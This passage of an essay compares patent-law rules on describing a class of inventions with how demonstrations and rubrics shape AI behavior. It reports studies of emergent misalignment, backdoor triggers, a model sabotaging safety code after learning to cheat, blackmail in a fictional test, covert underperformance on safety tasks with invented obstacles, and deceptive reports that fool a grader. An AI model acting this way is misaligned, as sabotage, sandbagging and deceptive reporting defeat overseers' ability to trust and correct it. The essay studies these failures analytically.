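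Burk and Lemley trace much of this to the imagined skilled person. The court seemed to believe that programmers are extremely skilled and that biotechnologists know very little about their own field. A skilled reader needs less disclosure but also finds more inventions obvious. (Teva experienced both effects: the antibodies were so well known that it lost its patents on them, and for the same reason it kept its patents on using them.)

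Burk and Lemley agree that the standard should vary with skill, but they think the court misjudged both groups by relying on a view of them from older cases. They call it "simply unrealistic" to expect an ordinary programmer to reconstruct any program from its purpose alone.

### Concepts that a model already has

The three findings in *Teva* have fairly close equivalents for a language model that has been through pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text.

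| Finding in *Teva* | Equivalent for a pretrained model | How a developer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists knew the class | The model has the concept | Ask it to sort unfamiliar cases into members and non-members |
| Humanizing was routine | The model can produce the behavior | Ask for the behavior directly on many kinds of task |
| Every member treats headache | Every behavior under the concept serves the goal | Search for a member that defeats the goal |

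If all three hold, the demonstration only has to show which concept the developer means, which is a much smaller task than teaching the behavior.

Few-shot prompting, where the demonstrations appear only in the prompt, often seems to work this way. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, made the method famous. A prompt might pair "cheese" with "fromage" and then give "umbrella". One pair of words is too little to teach French, but a model that learned French in training can infer from the pair that it should translate.

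Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues give a mathematical account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). On this account, the model behaves as if it were working out which concept c produced the examples E:

P(c | E) ∝ P(c) · P(E | c)

P(c) is how plausible the concept was before the examples, and P(E | c) is how likely the examples would be if that concept were the right one. The proof that this can happen is for a simplified kind of artificial text, so the formula only approximately describes a real model.

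One example can be enough, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer wants a model to state plainly what it has not finished. Before seeing any examples, the model gives a 1% probability that this is the intended behavior and a 2% probability that the intended behavior is to apologize at length when something goes wrong. The developer then shows it one short reply that names the missing file and does not apologize. If such a reply has a probability of 10% when the goal is plain statement and 0.1% when the goal is lengthy apology, the odds move from 2 to 1 against plain statement to 50 to 1 in favor of it.

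A grue-like rival such as "state what is unfinished before 2030, and conceal it afterward" fits the demonstration as well as the intended goal does, so the demonstration doesn't change the odds between them. If the rival was ten million times less plausible before the demonstration, it still is. Pretraining had already made the rival negligible, and the example did not reduce its odds further.

Min, Lyu and colleagues found evidence for this view in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). When they replaced the correct labels in classification examples with random ones, performance barely fell across 12 models, which suggests that the examples had mostly shown the models the kind of task and the possible answers. But Jerry Wei and colleagues reported in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) that when they reversed all the labels, large models tended to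 follow the reversed pattern. So examples can also teach larger models to contradict the answers they would otherwise have given.

### When the examples pick out the wrong class

A demonstration belongs to many classes, and the one a model picks out may include behavior that nobody wanted. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

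Two comparisons help explain the result. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. A model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class did not become misaligned either. The code in those examples was just as insecure. The difference was that a well-meaning assistant might have written it.

The rate of misaligned answers was lower, about 6%, on a broader set of questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance. It was also lower in the open models they tested. They also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. That model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a developer who didn't know the phrase could easily have missed the problem.

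Turner, Soligo and colleagues soon produced the effect without training on code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a very small model, with half a billion parameters. They also mention a survey in which experts, asked before the original result came out, found it highly unexpected. By the standard in *Fisher*, fine-tuning therefore looked like an unpredictable field.

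A model may generalize from bad code to bad behavior in general because the examples call up a type of character. Human writing contains many people who harm others in all sorts of ways, and very few who are kind and honest except when they write software. The 6,000 examples fit both types, so, as with the grue-like rule, the more familiar one remains much more likely. When the user asks for insecure code for a class, the examples also fit an ordinary helpful assistant, which is even more familiar.

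Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of internal model activity that was strongest on text by or about morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model give fewer. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behavior.

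Soligo, Turner and colleagues offer a complementary explanation in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2025). They trained a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved well, but only by adding a penalty for changing its behavior on other topics. Without the penalty, training favored general misalignment, which fit the examples more efficiently and was more stable.

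The same thing can happen in ordinary training if a model learns to cheat. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. When it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of this wider misbehavior, although the model still cheated. As with the security class, the context changed what the behavior implied about the assistant.

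The effect also doesn't depend on changing a model's weights. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025), Afonin and colleagues put narrow examples of bad behavior in the prompt. With 64 examples, three leading models gave broadly misaligned answers between 2% and 17% of the time. With 256 examples of the same kind, the rate reached as high as 58%.

The examples can also be harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give bird names from an 1838 book. A developer who checked every example would have found only old bird names. But the model then sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and cited the electric telegraph as a recent invention.

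## Which examples represent a class, and how many are needed

The 1838 bird names were correct and plentiful, but none of them showed how the developer wanted the model to answer questions about anything else. A few ordinary questions with modern answers would probably have helped more than another hundred bird names. Patent courts have addressed the difference between numerous examples and representative ones, and learning theory quantifies it.

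### Ariad's test for a class

In *Ariad*, the Federal Circuit confirmed two ways to satisfy the written description requirement for a genus. The disclosure can describe either a representative number of species or structural features that the members share, so that a skilled person can "visualize or recognize" the members. Those shared features resemble the common quality in the light-bulb case.

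The test comes from a 1997 case in which the University of California described the DNA for insulin in rats but claimed the DNA for insulin in mammals generally. The claim identified the DNA only by what it does, and the court held that describing the DNA of one mammal did not describe that of the rest. The patent in *Ariad* had a similar fault. It suggested three types of molecule that might reduce NF-κB activity but did not disclose a variety of substances that actually did so.

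The court declined to say how many species are enough, because the number differs between inventions and changes as a field progresses. In the 1997 case, it had held that the sequence of a protein did not describe the DNA that codes for it. By 2004 it accepted that scientists could routinely convert a protein's sequence into every DNA sequence that would produce it. A later reader could therefore learn more from the same disclosure. Similarly, a set of demonstrations too small for one model may be enough for its successor.

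Under *Ariad*, an inventor can also sometimes satisfy the requirement with no working examples, by identifying the invention precisely enough in words. Four years later, the same court found that about 300 examples were not enough.

### Three hundred antibodies from one corner

AbbVie had patented human antibodies against IL-12, a signaling protein that can cause psoriasis and rheumatoid arthritis when the body makes too much of it. The claims were functional, covering any fully human antibody that neutralizes IL-12 and detaches from it slowly enough. AbbVie disclosed the amino acid sequences of about 300 such antibodies. Janssen's drug Stelara also fit the claims, so AbbVie sued.

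In *AbbVie Deutschland GmbH & Co. v. Janssen Biotech, Inc.* (2014), the Federal Circuit upheld a jury's verdict that the claims were invalid. Judge Lourie's opinion relied on where the 300 antibodies came from. AbbVie had found one weak antibody, Joe-9, and made all the others by altering it. They shared at least 90% of their sequence in the variable regions, the parts of an antibody that attach to the target. More than 200 of them differed from one improved version by a single amino acid. Stelara's variable regions had only about 50% of their sequence in common with these.

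Scientists divide the variable regions of human antibodies into seven families of heavy chains and two classes of light chains, which makes 14 possible combinations. All 300 of AbbVie's antibodies had the same combination, and Stelara had a different one.

Lourie compared the class to a plot of land. If all the disclosed species are in one corner, the inventor has described only that corner. Lourie added that the comparison is imperfect, because a person who builds a house in one corner can still own the whole plot. But a claim, like a fence, only marks the boundary and doesn't show that anyone has explored what is inside.

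AbbVie replied that its antibodies represented the class because they covered the full range of release rates in the claims. Lourie answered that the release rate is the result the inventor wants, and the antibody's structure produces that result. AbbVie's examples varied widely in release rate but very little in structure.

A developer can easily make the same mistake. Suppose 300 demonstrations of honest reporting include complete successes, near misses and total failures, but in all of them the assistant updates files and any failure produces an error message. Despite their varied outcomes, the demonstrations don't show the assistant what to do when a booking site fails without an error message, or when the only sign of trouble is that a test finished suspiciously fast.

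AbbVie had weak grounds for claiming antibodies that nobody had seen, even if one objects that the court judged it with hindsight. AbbVie filed its first application in 1999, before Janssen's side had filed on its own antibodies, and said it had disclosed every known member of the class except Stelara. Its examples may well have been representative of everything anyone had seen. But AbbVie had little evidence about antibodies unlike its examples, and an expert testified that even antibodies 80% similar to its best one could attach to completely different targets.

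### Blaze marks

A disclosure can also fail by covering too much. Seagen's patent concerned cancer drugs that consist of an antibody, a cell-killing drug and a linker that holds them together. The linker can include a short chain of amino acids. In 2019 Seagen claimed linkers in which this chain is a tetrapeptide (four amino acids) made only of glycine and phenylalanine. Phenylalanine comes in two mirror-image forms, so there are three choices for each position and 3⁴ = 81 such tetrapeptides. Daiichi Sankyo's cancer drug Enhertu, which became public in 2015, contains one of them.

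Seagen needed a date earlier than 2015, so it relied on a 2004 application. That application allowed 83 choices for each position, counting mirror-image forms, so it covered 83⁴ = 47,458,321 tetrapeptides, including all 81 that Seagen later claimed. A jury sided with Seagen and awarded it about $41.8 million plus an 8% royalty.

The Federal Circuit reversed the judgment in December 2025, in *Seagen Inc. v. Daiichi Sankyo Company, Ltd.* Judge Lourie, who again wrote the opinion, borrowed a comparison from *Ruschig*, the case about half a million possible compounds. People used to mark trails through a forest by cutting "blaze marks" into the trees. Similarly, an inventor who discloses a huge class and later claims a few of its members must have marked those members in the disclosure. The 81 tetrapeptides made up about one in 586,000 of those covered, and nothing in the 2004 application singled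 them out. Seagen's lead inventor admitted to first seeing such a tetrapeptide in a drug of this kind when Enhertu became public.

Seagen's best evidence was a tetrapeptide that the application did name, glycine-phenylalanine-leucine-glycine. Its expert testified that replacing the leucine to get a tetrapeptide of only glycine and phenylalanine would be a "straightforward leap". Lourie rejected this argument, writing, "That which one must leap to is obviously not there."

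The numbers support this. Changing one amino acid in the named tetrapeptide gives 328 others (4 × 82), only three of which are among the 81. Enhertu's sequence, glycine-glycine-phenylalanine-glycine, differs from the named one by two amino acids. A shorter list might have been enough, because in an earlier case a court let an applicant claim one of 14 options that the application had listed individually.

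The court also held that the patent did not enable its claims, which covered linkers carrying any drug that came loose inside the patient's cells. Scientists would have had to test each combination to see whether the drug came loose.

A written guide for an AI system can permit many behaviors without indicating which one the developer wants. Suppose it lists 39 things that a final report may mention and lets the assistant include any combination of them. That permits 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, combinations, including the one the developer wants, but the guide doesn't favor it. A single good demonstration would show the assistant which one to choose.

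The comparison with patent law is limited because the written description requirement concerns what the inventor had invented by a certain date. If readers must infer something the description doesn't indicate, that counts against the inventor. A developer only needs the model to arrive at the right behavior, so a missing indication does no harm if the model reliably makes the inference.

### How many random examples are enough

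Courts can decide that 300 examples are too few without saying how many would do. Learning theory does give a number, but only under strict assumptions. The learner considers a fixed set H of rules, one of which is correct. Someone draws examples at random from the situations in which the learner will later work, and labels them correctly. The learner then picks any rule in H that fits all of them. The standard bound for this case is

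m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Here m is the number of examples, |H| is the number of rules in H, and ln is the natural logarithm. As before, ε is the error rate the developer will accept. The symbol δ is the accepted risk that an unlucky sample leaves the learner with a rule whose error rate exceeds ε.

The proof starts with a rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. Such a rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). At most |H| rules are this bad, so the probability that any of them fits every example is below |H| · e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

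The earlier warning example has ten features and 1,024 situations. If the learner considers only rules of the form "warn if all of these features are present", each feature is either on the list or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, which happens to equal the number of situations. For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. The bound is then 20 × (6.93 + 3.00), or about 198.5, so 199 random examples are enough.

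Doubling the number of possible rules adds only about 14 examples, while halving the error rate doubles the number of examples needed. But the number of possible rules can grow extremely fast. If any of the 2¹⁰²⁴ rules might be correct, the bound gives a sample size of 14,256 random examples, far more than there are situations.

This crude count is useless for a language model. A model with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has up to 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so the bound would require over 200 billion examples. Developers often get good results with a few thousand. One reason is that a pretrained model starts with much more weight on some rules than others. A refined version of the bound replaces |H| with 1/P, where P is the weight the learner gave its final rule before seeing any examples. If that weight was 1%, 153 examples are enough, however many other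 rules the learner considered.

### Choosing the examples

A teacher who knows the rule can often do much better than random sampling. Suppose the assistant should warn if a file went unread, the user asked for a review of that file, and the user doesn't already know about the gap. The other seven features are irrelevant. Four examples settle the rule:

- A situation with those three features and none of the other seven, labeled "warn".
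- A situation in which every feature is present except the unread file, labeled "don't warn".
- A situation in which every feature is present except the request to review the file, labeled "don't warn".
- A situation in which every feature is present except the user's ignorance of the gap, labeled "don't warn".

The example labeled "warn" shows that the other seven features are unnecessary. Each of the other three examples is a near miss that shows one of the three features is necessary. Only one of the 1,024 rules fits all four examples, so the learner will find it even without knowing that someone chose the examples carefully.

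*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns, 1995) studies this kind of teaching and defines the teaching dimension of a class of rules as the smallest number of examples with which a teacher can single out any rule in the class, so the hardest rule determines it. For lists of required features, the teaching dimension is 10, because a rule that requires nine or all ten features takes ten examples.

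| Rules the learner considers | Number of rules | Random examples sufficient for 5% error with 95% confidence | Chosen examples that settle the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn if all of certain features are present | 1,024 | 199 | 4 if three features matter, 10 at most |
| Never warn, or warn in exactly one situation | 1,025 | 199 | 1,024 for "never warn" |
| Any rule at all | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 14,256 | 1,024 |

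The middle row shows why rare exceptions are hard to rule out. To teach "never warn", the teacher has to show every situation, because any situation left out could be the exception. If all situations are equally common, a learner that wrongly infers an exception will err in only about one case in a thousand, which may not matter for warnings. But if the rule is "never delete the user's backups", an exception that rare could still be a disaster, and a random sample of 199 situations would probably miss it.

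In practice, a developer has to guess which rival rules a model could infer from the examples. Near misses exclude only the rivals the developer thought of, and the four examples above would not be enough if the rival rules could also depend on the day of the week.

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) showed in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* that carefully chosen demonstrations can help artificial learners. They trained simulated robot arms to arrange three blocks. Suppose a green block and a red block are already close together, and the goal is to get the blue block close to the green one. If a teacher pushes the blue block over to them, it also ends up close to the red one, so the learner can't tell which was intended. A better teacher moves the green block over to the blue one, leaving the red one behind.

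The researchers trained an ordinary teacher only to reach each goal. They also trained a "pedagogical" teacher, which earned an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from its actions. They compared the teachers in 500 situations where one demonstration could achieve two different goals. The ordinary teacher's demonstrations failed to distinguish the goals in 64% of situations, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher's.

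| Demonstrations per goal | Correct goal inferred, ordinary teacher and learner | Correct goal inferred, pedagogical teacher and specially trained learner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.9% | 69.2% |
| 500 | 68.9% | 82.2% |
| 1,000 | 75.3% | 84.7% |

The specially trained learner had practiced inferring goals from its own movements. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the improved teacher and learner did about as well as the ordinary pair did with 500. Much of the gain came from the learner. Improving only the teacher raised accuracy at 100 demonstrations to 49.6%, while improving only the learner raised it to 61.3%. These were small agents with 35 possible goals, so the figures don't carry over to language models. They do show that better-chosen demonstrations matter most when there are few of them.

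### Inputs unlike the examples

The bound assumes that the examples come from the same mix of situations that the learner will face in use. If some kinds of situation are up to w times as common in use as they were among the examples, mistakes on them count up to w times as much, so the error rate can be as high as w × ε. If the examples could never have included a situation that comes up in use, the bound gives no guarantee about it, however many examples there are.

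The classic demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The layouts varied, but in training the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels while the intended goal did not. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the problem much less common. Thousands more layouts with the coin at the far right would not have distinguished the goal of reaching the coin from that of reaching the end of the level.

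Language models have shown similar gaps. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used ordinary safety training on chat-style requests to try to correct the wider misbehavior of a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model then behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved on tasks where it worked as an agent. The chat-style requests represented only one part of the model's work, and a developer who tested only those would have thought the training had succeeded.

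A model's behavior can depend on whether it thinks a situation is real. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting in a fictional dilemma. It blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. The model's belief may not have caused the difference, since how it happened to reason in a given run could have affected both its belief and its action. If the belief did matter, a developer would have trouble writing representative examples, because a model may recognize many of them as artificial.

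In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as AI capabilities research, but about 10% on matched tasks framed as safety research. The model did not tell the user that it was doing worse work. Staff had also seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI thought the model would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The newer model's gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

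The two versions of each task would have looked nearly the same to a programmer. A developer who had collected examples of honest reporting from capabilities research would have had little reason to think the examples left out anything important. So whether examples are representative depends on the differences the *learner* responds to, and the developer may not discover these until the model behaves differently.

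Even close variants of one question can produce different results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

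Part of this drop is expected even if the answers are independent, because four answers that each have a 97% chance of being right will all be right only about 89% of the time. The researchers also selected questions on which a failure would be surprising. Since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, many probably came from misreading a picture rather than from learning the wrong goal. Still, one correct answer is weaker evidence about the next variant than it looks. One model was right at least once in nearly every family but consistently right in fewer than a fifth.

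### Inputs that did not exist when the examples were chosen

A developer can't include situations that don't exist yet among the examples. Patent law has a similar problem, because claims often cover things that people invent later, before the patent expires. Durham (2016) argues in *Patent Scope and Enablement in Rapidly Developing Arts* that US courts have treated such claims inconsistently.

Some decisions excuse inventors from teaching forms of an invention that did not exist when they applied. In *In re Hogan* (1977), the applicants claimed a class of solid polymers based on a 1953 application that taught only how to make a crystalline kind. The claims also covered an amorphous kind, which did not exist until 1962. The court held that the applicants did not have to teach the amorphous kind, because requiring this would impose "an impossible burden on inventors".

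In other cases, courts have used later inventions as evidence against the patent. *MagSil v. Hitachi* (2012) concerned hard-disk sensors that rely on a change in electrical resistance. The inventors had achieved a change of 11.8% and claimed every change of "at least 10%". Other researchers later reached 604%, and the court held the claims invalid because the patent did not explain how to achieve a change that large.

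*Plant Genetic Systems v. DeKalb* (2003) suggests a way to tell such cases apart. The patent claimed plants genetically engineered to resist certain herbicides. All of its working examples were plants like tobacco and tomato, whose seedlings have two leaves. Corn belongs to a group whose seedlings have one leaf, and scientists could not reliably engineer that group until later. The court did not excuse this gap, because people already knew about such plants and wanted to engineer them.

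Durham proposes a rule based on what an applicant could foresee. A claim that covers things the patent doesn't enable should fail, unless nobody could reasonably have expected the applicant to write a claim that left them out. That would excuse an applicant in three circumstances:

- The later development was unforeseeable.
- The part that the patent doesn't enable is tangential to the invention, meaning that it adds something to the invention rather than replacing part of it.
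- The applicant had some other good reason for not writing a narrower claim, such as a lack of suitable words.

In *MagSil*, the inventors apparently believed that a change of 100% was the theoretical limit. Durham would excuse them for not foreseeing 604% if they had taught how to get close to 100%. But they taught only 11.8%, so their claims would have gone far beyond their disclosure even if 100% had been the limit. The inventors in *Liebel-Flarsheim v. Medrad* (2007) had even less excuse. Their patent described medical injectors with a jacket to stop the syringe from bursting. They had explored a design without a jacket and abandoned it as too risky, then broadened their claims to cover such designs after a competitor made one.

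The same distinctions can help a developer decide which examples to add. For an assistant that should admit unfinished work, a new programming language is probably tangential, because the assistant can still compare what it did with what the user asked for. A new ability to delegate work to other agents does call for new examples, because the assistant would have to judge whether an agent's report is true before repeating it, and no example about its own work would have taught it to do that. A developer who plans to add delegation next year can foresee this and write the examples now.

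The comparison with patents is less helpful for unforeseeable inputs. An inventor who is excused for not foreseeing something keeps the patent, but excusing a developer doesn't make the assistant behave any better. A developer can, however, add examples and retrain the model, whereas a patent applicant can't add new material to an application after filing it. Retraining helps only if somebody notices that the inputs have changed. For example, an assistant that reports its own failures honestly could pass on another agent's false reports for months before anyone compared them with the files.

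## Rubrics and the difference between testing a behavior and specifying it

A developer who discovers those false reports needs new examples, and writing hundreds of good reports takes time. Writing down how to recognize a good report is often quicker, which is much of the appeal of a rubric. But a rubric is a test for sorting existing behaviors into acceptable and unacceptable, not a specification of what the learner should produce.

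Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. They can test any pair perfectly by multiplying, but they have little idea which pairs to try. A hint that 8,051 is 90² − 7² is much closer to a specification, because that expression factors into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. In *Holland Furniture*, the broad claim gave glue makers only a test, which was to make glue from a starch and see how well it performed.

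The same sentence can specify a behavior or test for it. "The reply names every file that the assistant did not update" is an instruction if the assistant reads it before replying, and a test if only the grader reads it. In rubric training, usually only the grader does. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. When they put the medical rubrics in the prompt, the model earned about 75% of the available credit from a panel of three stronger models, even before training. In a training run with a weak grader, the model never came within 45 percentage points of that performance without seeing the rubric.

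This comparison makes the instruction look more effective than it is. The rubrics list facts that a good answer should contain, so they gave the model part of the answer. A developer can't write such a list for every future question, which is why they train the model.

Training on a rubric is generate-and-test on a large scale. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write 16 replies to each of 12,519 medical questions in each of five passes, which produced about a million scored replies. Amgen's roadmap worked in much the same way, but a scientist who followed it learned little from an antibody that failed. In rubric training, each graded reply changes the model, so its later replies are more likely to pass.

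### If a machine does the searching

The Supreme Court rejected Amgen's roadmap because it left scientists with too much trial and error. If a machine can try millions of candidates with little effort, the experimentation may no longer be undue. An inventor or an AI developer would then need to supply little more than a good test.

The amount of testing was at issue in *Amgen*. According to Noonan (2021), Amgen had screened 3,000 antibodies to find 85 that blocked more than 90% of the binding between PCSK9 and the receptor, or about one in 35. Proskauer's *CAFC Tightens Enablement Standard for Functional Claiming of Antibodies* reports that Amgen argued only about 400 antibodies fell within its claims. Sanofi instead wanted to count the candidates that scientists would have to make and test, and the Federal Circuit gave weight to that argument. On Sanofi's count, cheaper testing would make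 a large difference.

Bargmann and Bohrer (2025) conclude in *AlphaFold 3, AI, Antibody Patents, the Future of Broad Pharmaceutical Patent Claims* that AI can overcome the enablement problem that now limits antibody patents. According to the summary in IPWatchdog's *Is AI the Answer for Meeting Patent Enablement Requirements?*, they argue that AI tools can predict many variants of an antibody from one known sequence, so scientists no longer face undue experimentation.

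The Amgen expert who said that nobody could yet work out an antibody's structure from its sequence predicted that somebody would win a Nobel Prize for doing so. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind won a share of the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. Lee reports in the *NYU Journal of Intellectual Property & Entertainment Law* that a public database now holds more than 214 million predicted structures, compared with about 230,000 determined by experiment. AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, also models how an antibody and its target fit together.

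AI tools can also simulate thousands of possible designs, leaving scientists fewer to make and test, according to IPWatchdog. If one in ten of the remaining designs bound its target, a scientist would need to make about ten to get one that binds, compared with about 60 antibodies in *Baxalta* to get one with the claimed effect.

Lee imagines a future patent that discloses 26 antibodies the inventors made and tested, then claims another 300 that passed a simulation. This patent might well satisfy *Amgen*, but it would cover only 326 antibodies. An inventor who wants to claim millions of antibodies has to answer several objections.

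Amgen's antibodies had to block PCSK9 as well as bind to it, so scientists would still have to test each design in a laboratory. A good success rate also shows only that people can get *some* working antibody. In *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2021), the Federal Circuit pointed out that the claims named three amino acids that none of Amgen's disclosed antibodies bound to. A design tool that produced mostly familiar kinds of antibody would leave such gaps.

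The inventor may also have taught very little. Venable's *AI and Enablement After Amgen v. Sanofi* (2025) accepts that better prediction could reduce the number of examples a patent needs. But if the patent leaves out the AI methods or data a reader would need, challengers could say that it states only a functional goal. If the patent depends on a private model, most readers would also be unable to use that model.

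A tool that makes it easy to fill in the members of a class may also make the class obvious. A commenter on IPWatchdog's article argued that if an idea plus an AI system is enough to enable a claim, it should also be enough to make the claim obvious. Another commenter objected that an examiner has to show why skilled people would have combined earlier publications, and an AI system is not a publication. The objection is fair, but the skilled person can presumably use the ordinary tools of the field. pharmaphorum's *Patentability and predictability in AI-assisted drug discovery* suggests that these tools may already include AI for small molecules. Teva faced the same trade-off between enablement and obviousness with its antibodies.

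Courts also judge a disclosure by what skilled people could do when the inventor applied for the patent, so AlphaFold can't help Amgen's old patents. IPWatchdog found no court opinion on using AI to predict further examples, and Venable reported in October 2025 that courts had not directly addressed AI's role in enablement.

These objections limit the easy-search argument but don't defeat it. If scientists could make and accurately test any candidate with almost no effort, it would be hard to call the work undue. But the tests must be accurate. Amgen's laboratory screen measured whether an antibody blocked PCSK9. A computer model only predicts whether it would, and a rubric grader only judges whether a reply looks good.

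### How selection favors the mistakes

Suppose one drug candidate in a million works, and a computer screening program passes every working candidate but also one in a thousand of the others. A search through a million candidates will turn up about one that works and a thousand that don't, while a search through a billion will turn up about a thousand that work and a million that don't. In both searches, more than 99.9% of the candidates that pass don't work. A drug company can then find the working ones with laboratory tests, but a developer who trains a model on a grader's scores often has no better test to apply to every reply.

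Training can also raise the share of false passes, because it selects repeatedly. Suppose an assistant starts out writing three kinds of report about unfinished work:

- Good reports make up 20% of the total. The grader passes 90% of them and misreads the rest.
- Plainly bad reports make up 79.9%. The grader passes 5% of them.
- Deceptive reports make up 0.1%. They put a tick and a confident comment beside every file, and the grader always passes them.

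In each round, training multiplies the frequency of each kind of report by its pass rate, then rescales the frequencies so they add up to 100%. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but it also makes whatever scores well more common.

| Rounds of selection | Reports that the grader passes | Share of passing reports that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.1% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 90.0% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 90.4% | 4.4% |
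| 50 | 94.9% | 52% |
| 80 | 99.6% | 96% |

At first the grader works very well, and plainly bad reports almost disappear. After that, deceptive reports have a small advantage over good ones, because they always pass and good ones pass only nine times in ten. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of deceptive to good reports by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Good reports start out 200 times as common as deceptive ones, but after 50 rounds the two kinds are about equally common. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see it rise the whole time.

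Stronger selection doesn't always have this effect. Deceptive reports would die out if they passed only 80% of the time, and the ratio would stay at 200 to 1 if good reports always passed. Problems arise when some bad behavior scores better than the good behavior and the model can find it. Real graders make this possible because they make mistakes in both directions. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the weaker grader judged the untrained model's replies to medical questions. Measured against the majority view of the three stronger models, it wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its judgments and wrongly refused it in 6.8%.

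### When the grader misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues studied two ways rubric training can go wrong. A grader may give credit for a criterion that the reply doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. To study grader error, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with two graders, GPT-4o-mini and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in training, checked the results using the same rubrics.

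Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. They then calculated the share of this new credit, weighted by each criterion's importance, that all three panel models rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini as grader | GPT-OSS-120B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
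| New credit that the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credit that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

So most of what the medical model learned late in training with the weaker grader was how to get credit it didn't deserve. Larger versions of the model, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weaker grader improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger grader largely kept its improvement.

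The mistakes fell into three groups of roughly equal size. In the first, the grader gave full credit to a reply that met only part of a criterion. For example, a reply that only named the missing file might get full credit for "names the missing file and explains what went wrong." In the second, the grader credited a statement that the reply had only implied. In the third, the grader accepted something on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both graders made the three kinds in nearly the same proportions.

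The panel can be wrong too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with human medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 on a 100-point measure of agreement, and the three panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Some of the credit the panel rejected in the stronger grader's runs may reflect disagreement between equally good graders. Such disagreement would not easily explain the steep rise with GPT-4o-mini, which HealthBench also supports.

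### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect grader would reward the wrong replies if the rubric omitted an important criterion. To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared replies from the medical model trained with the stronger grader with those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

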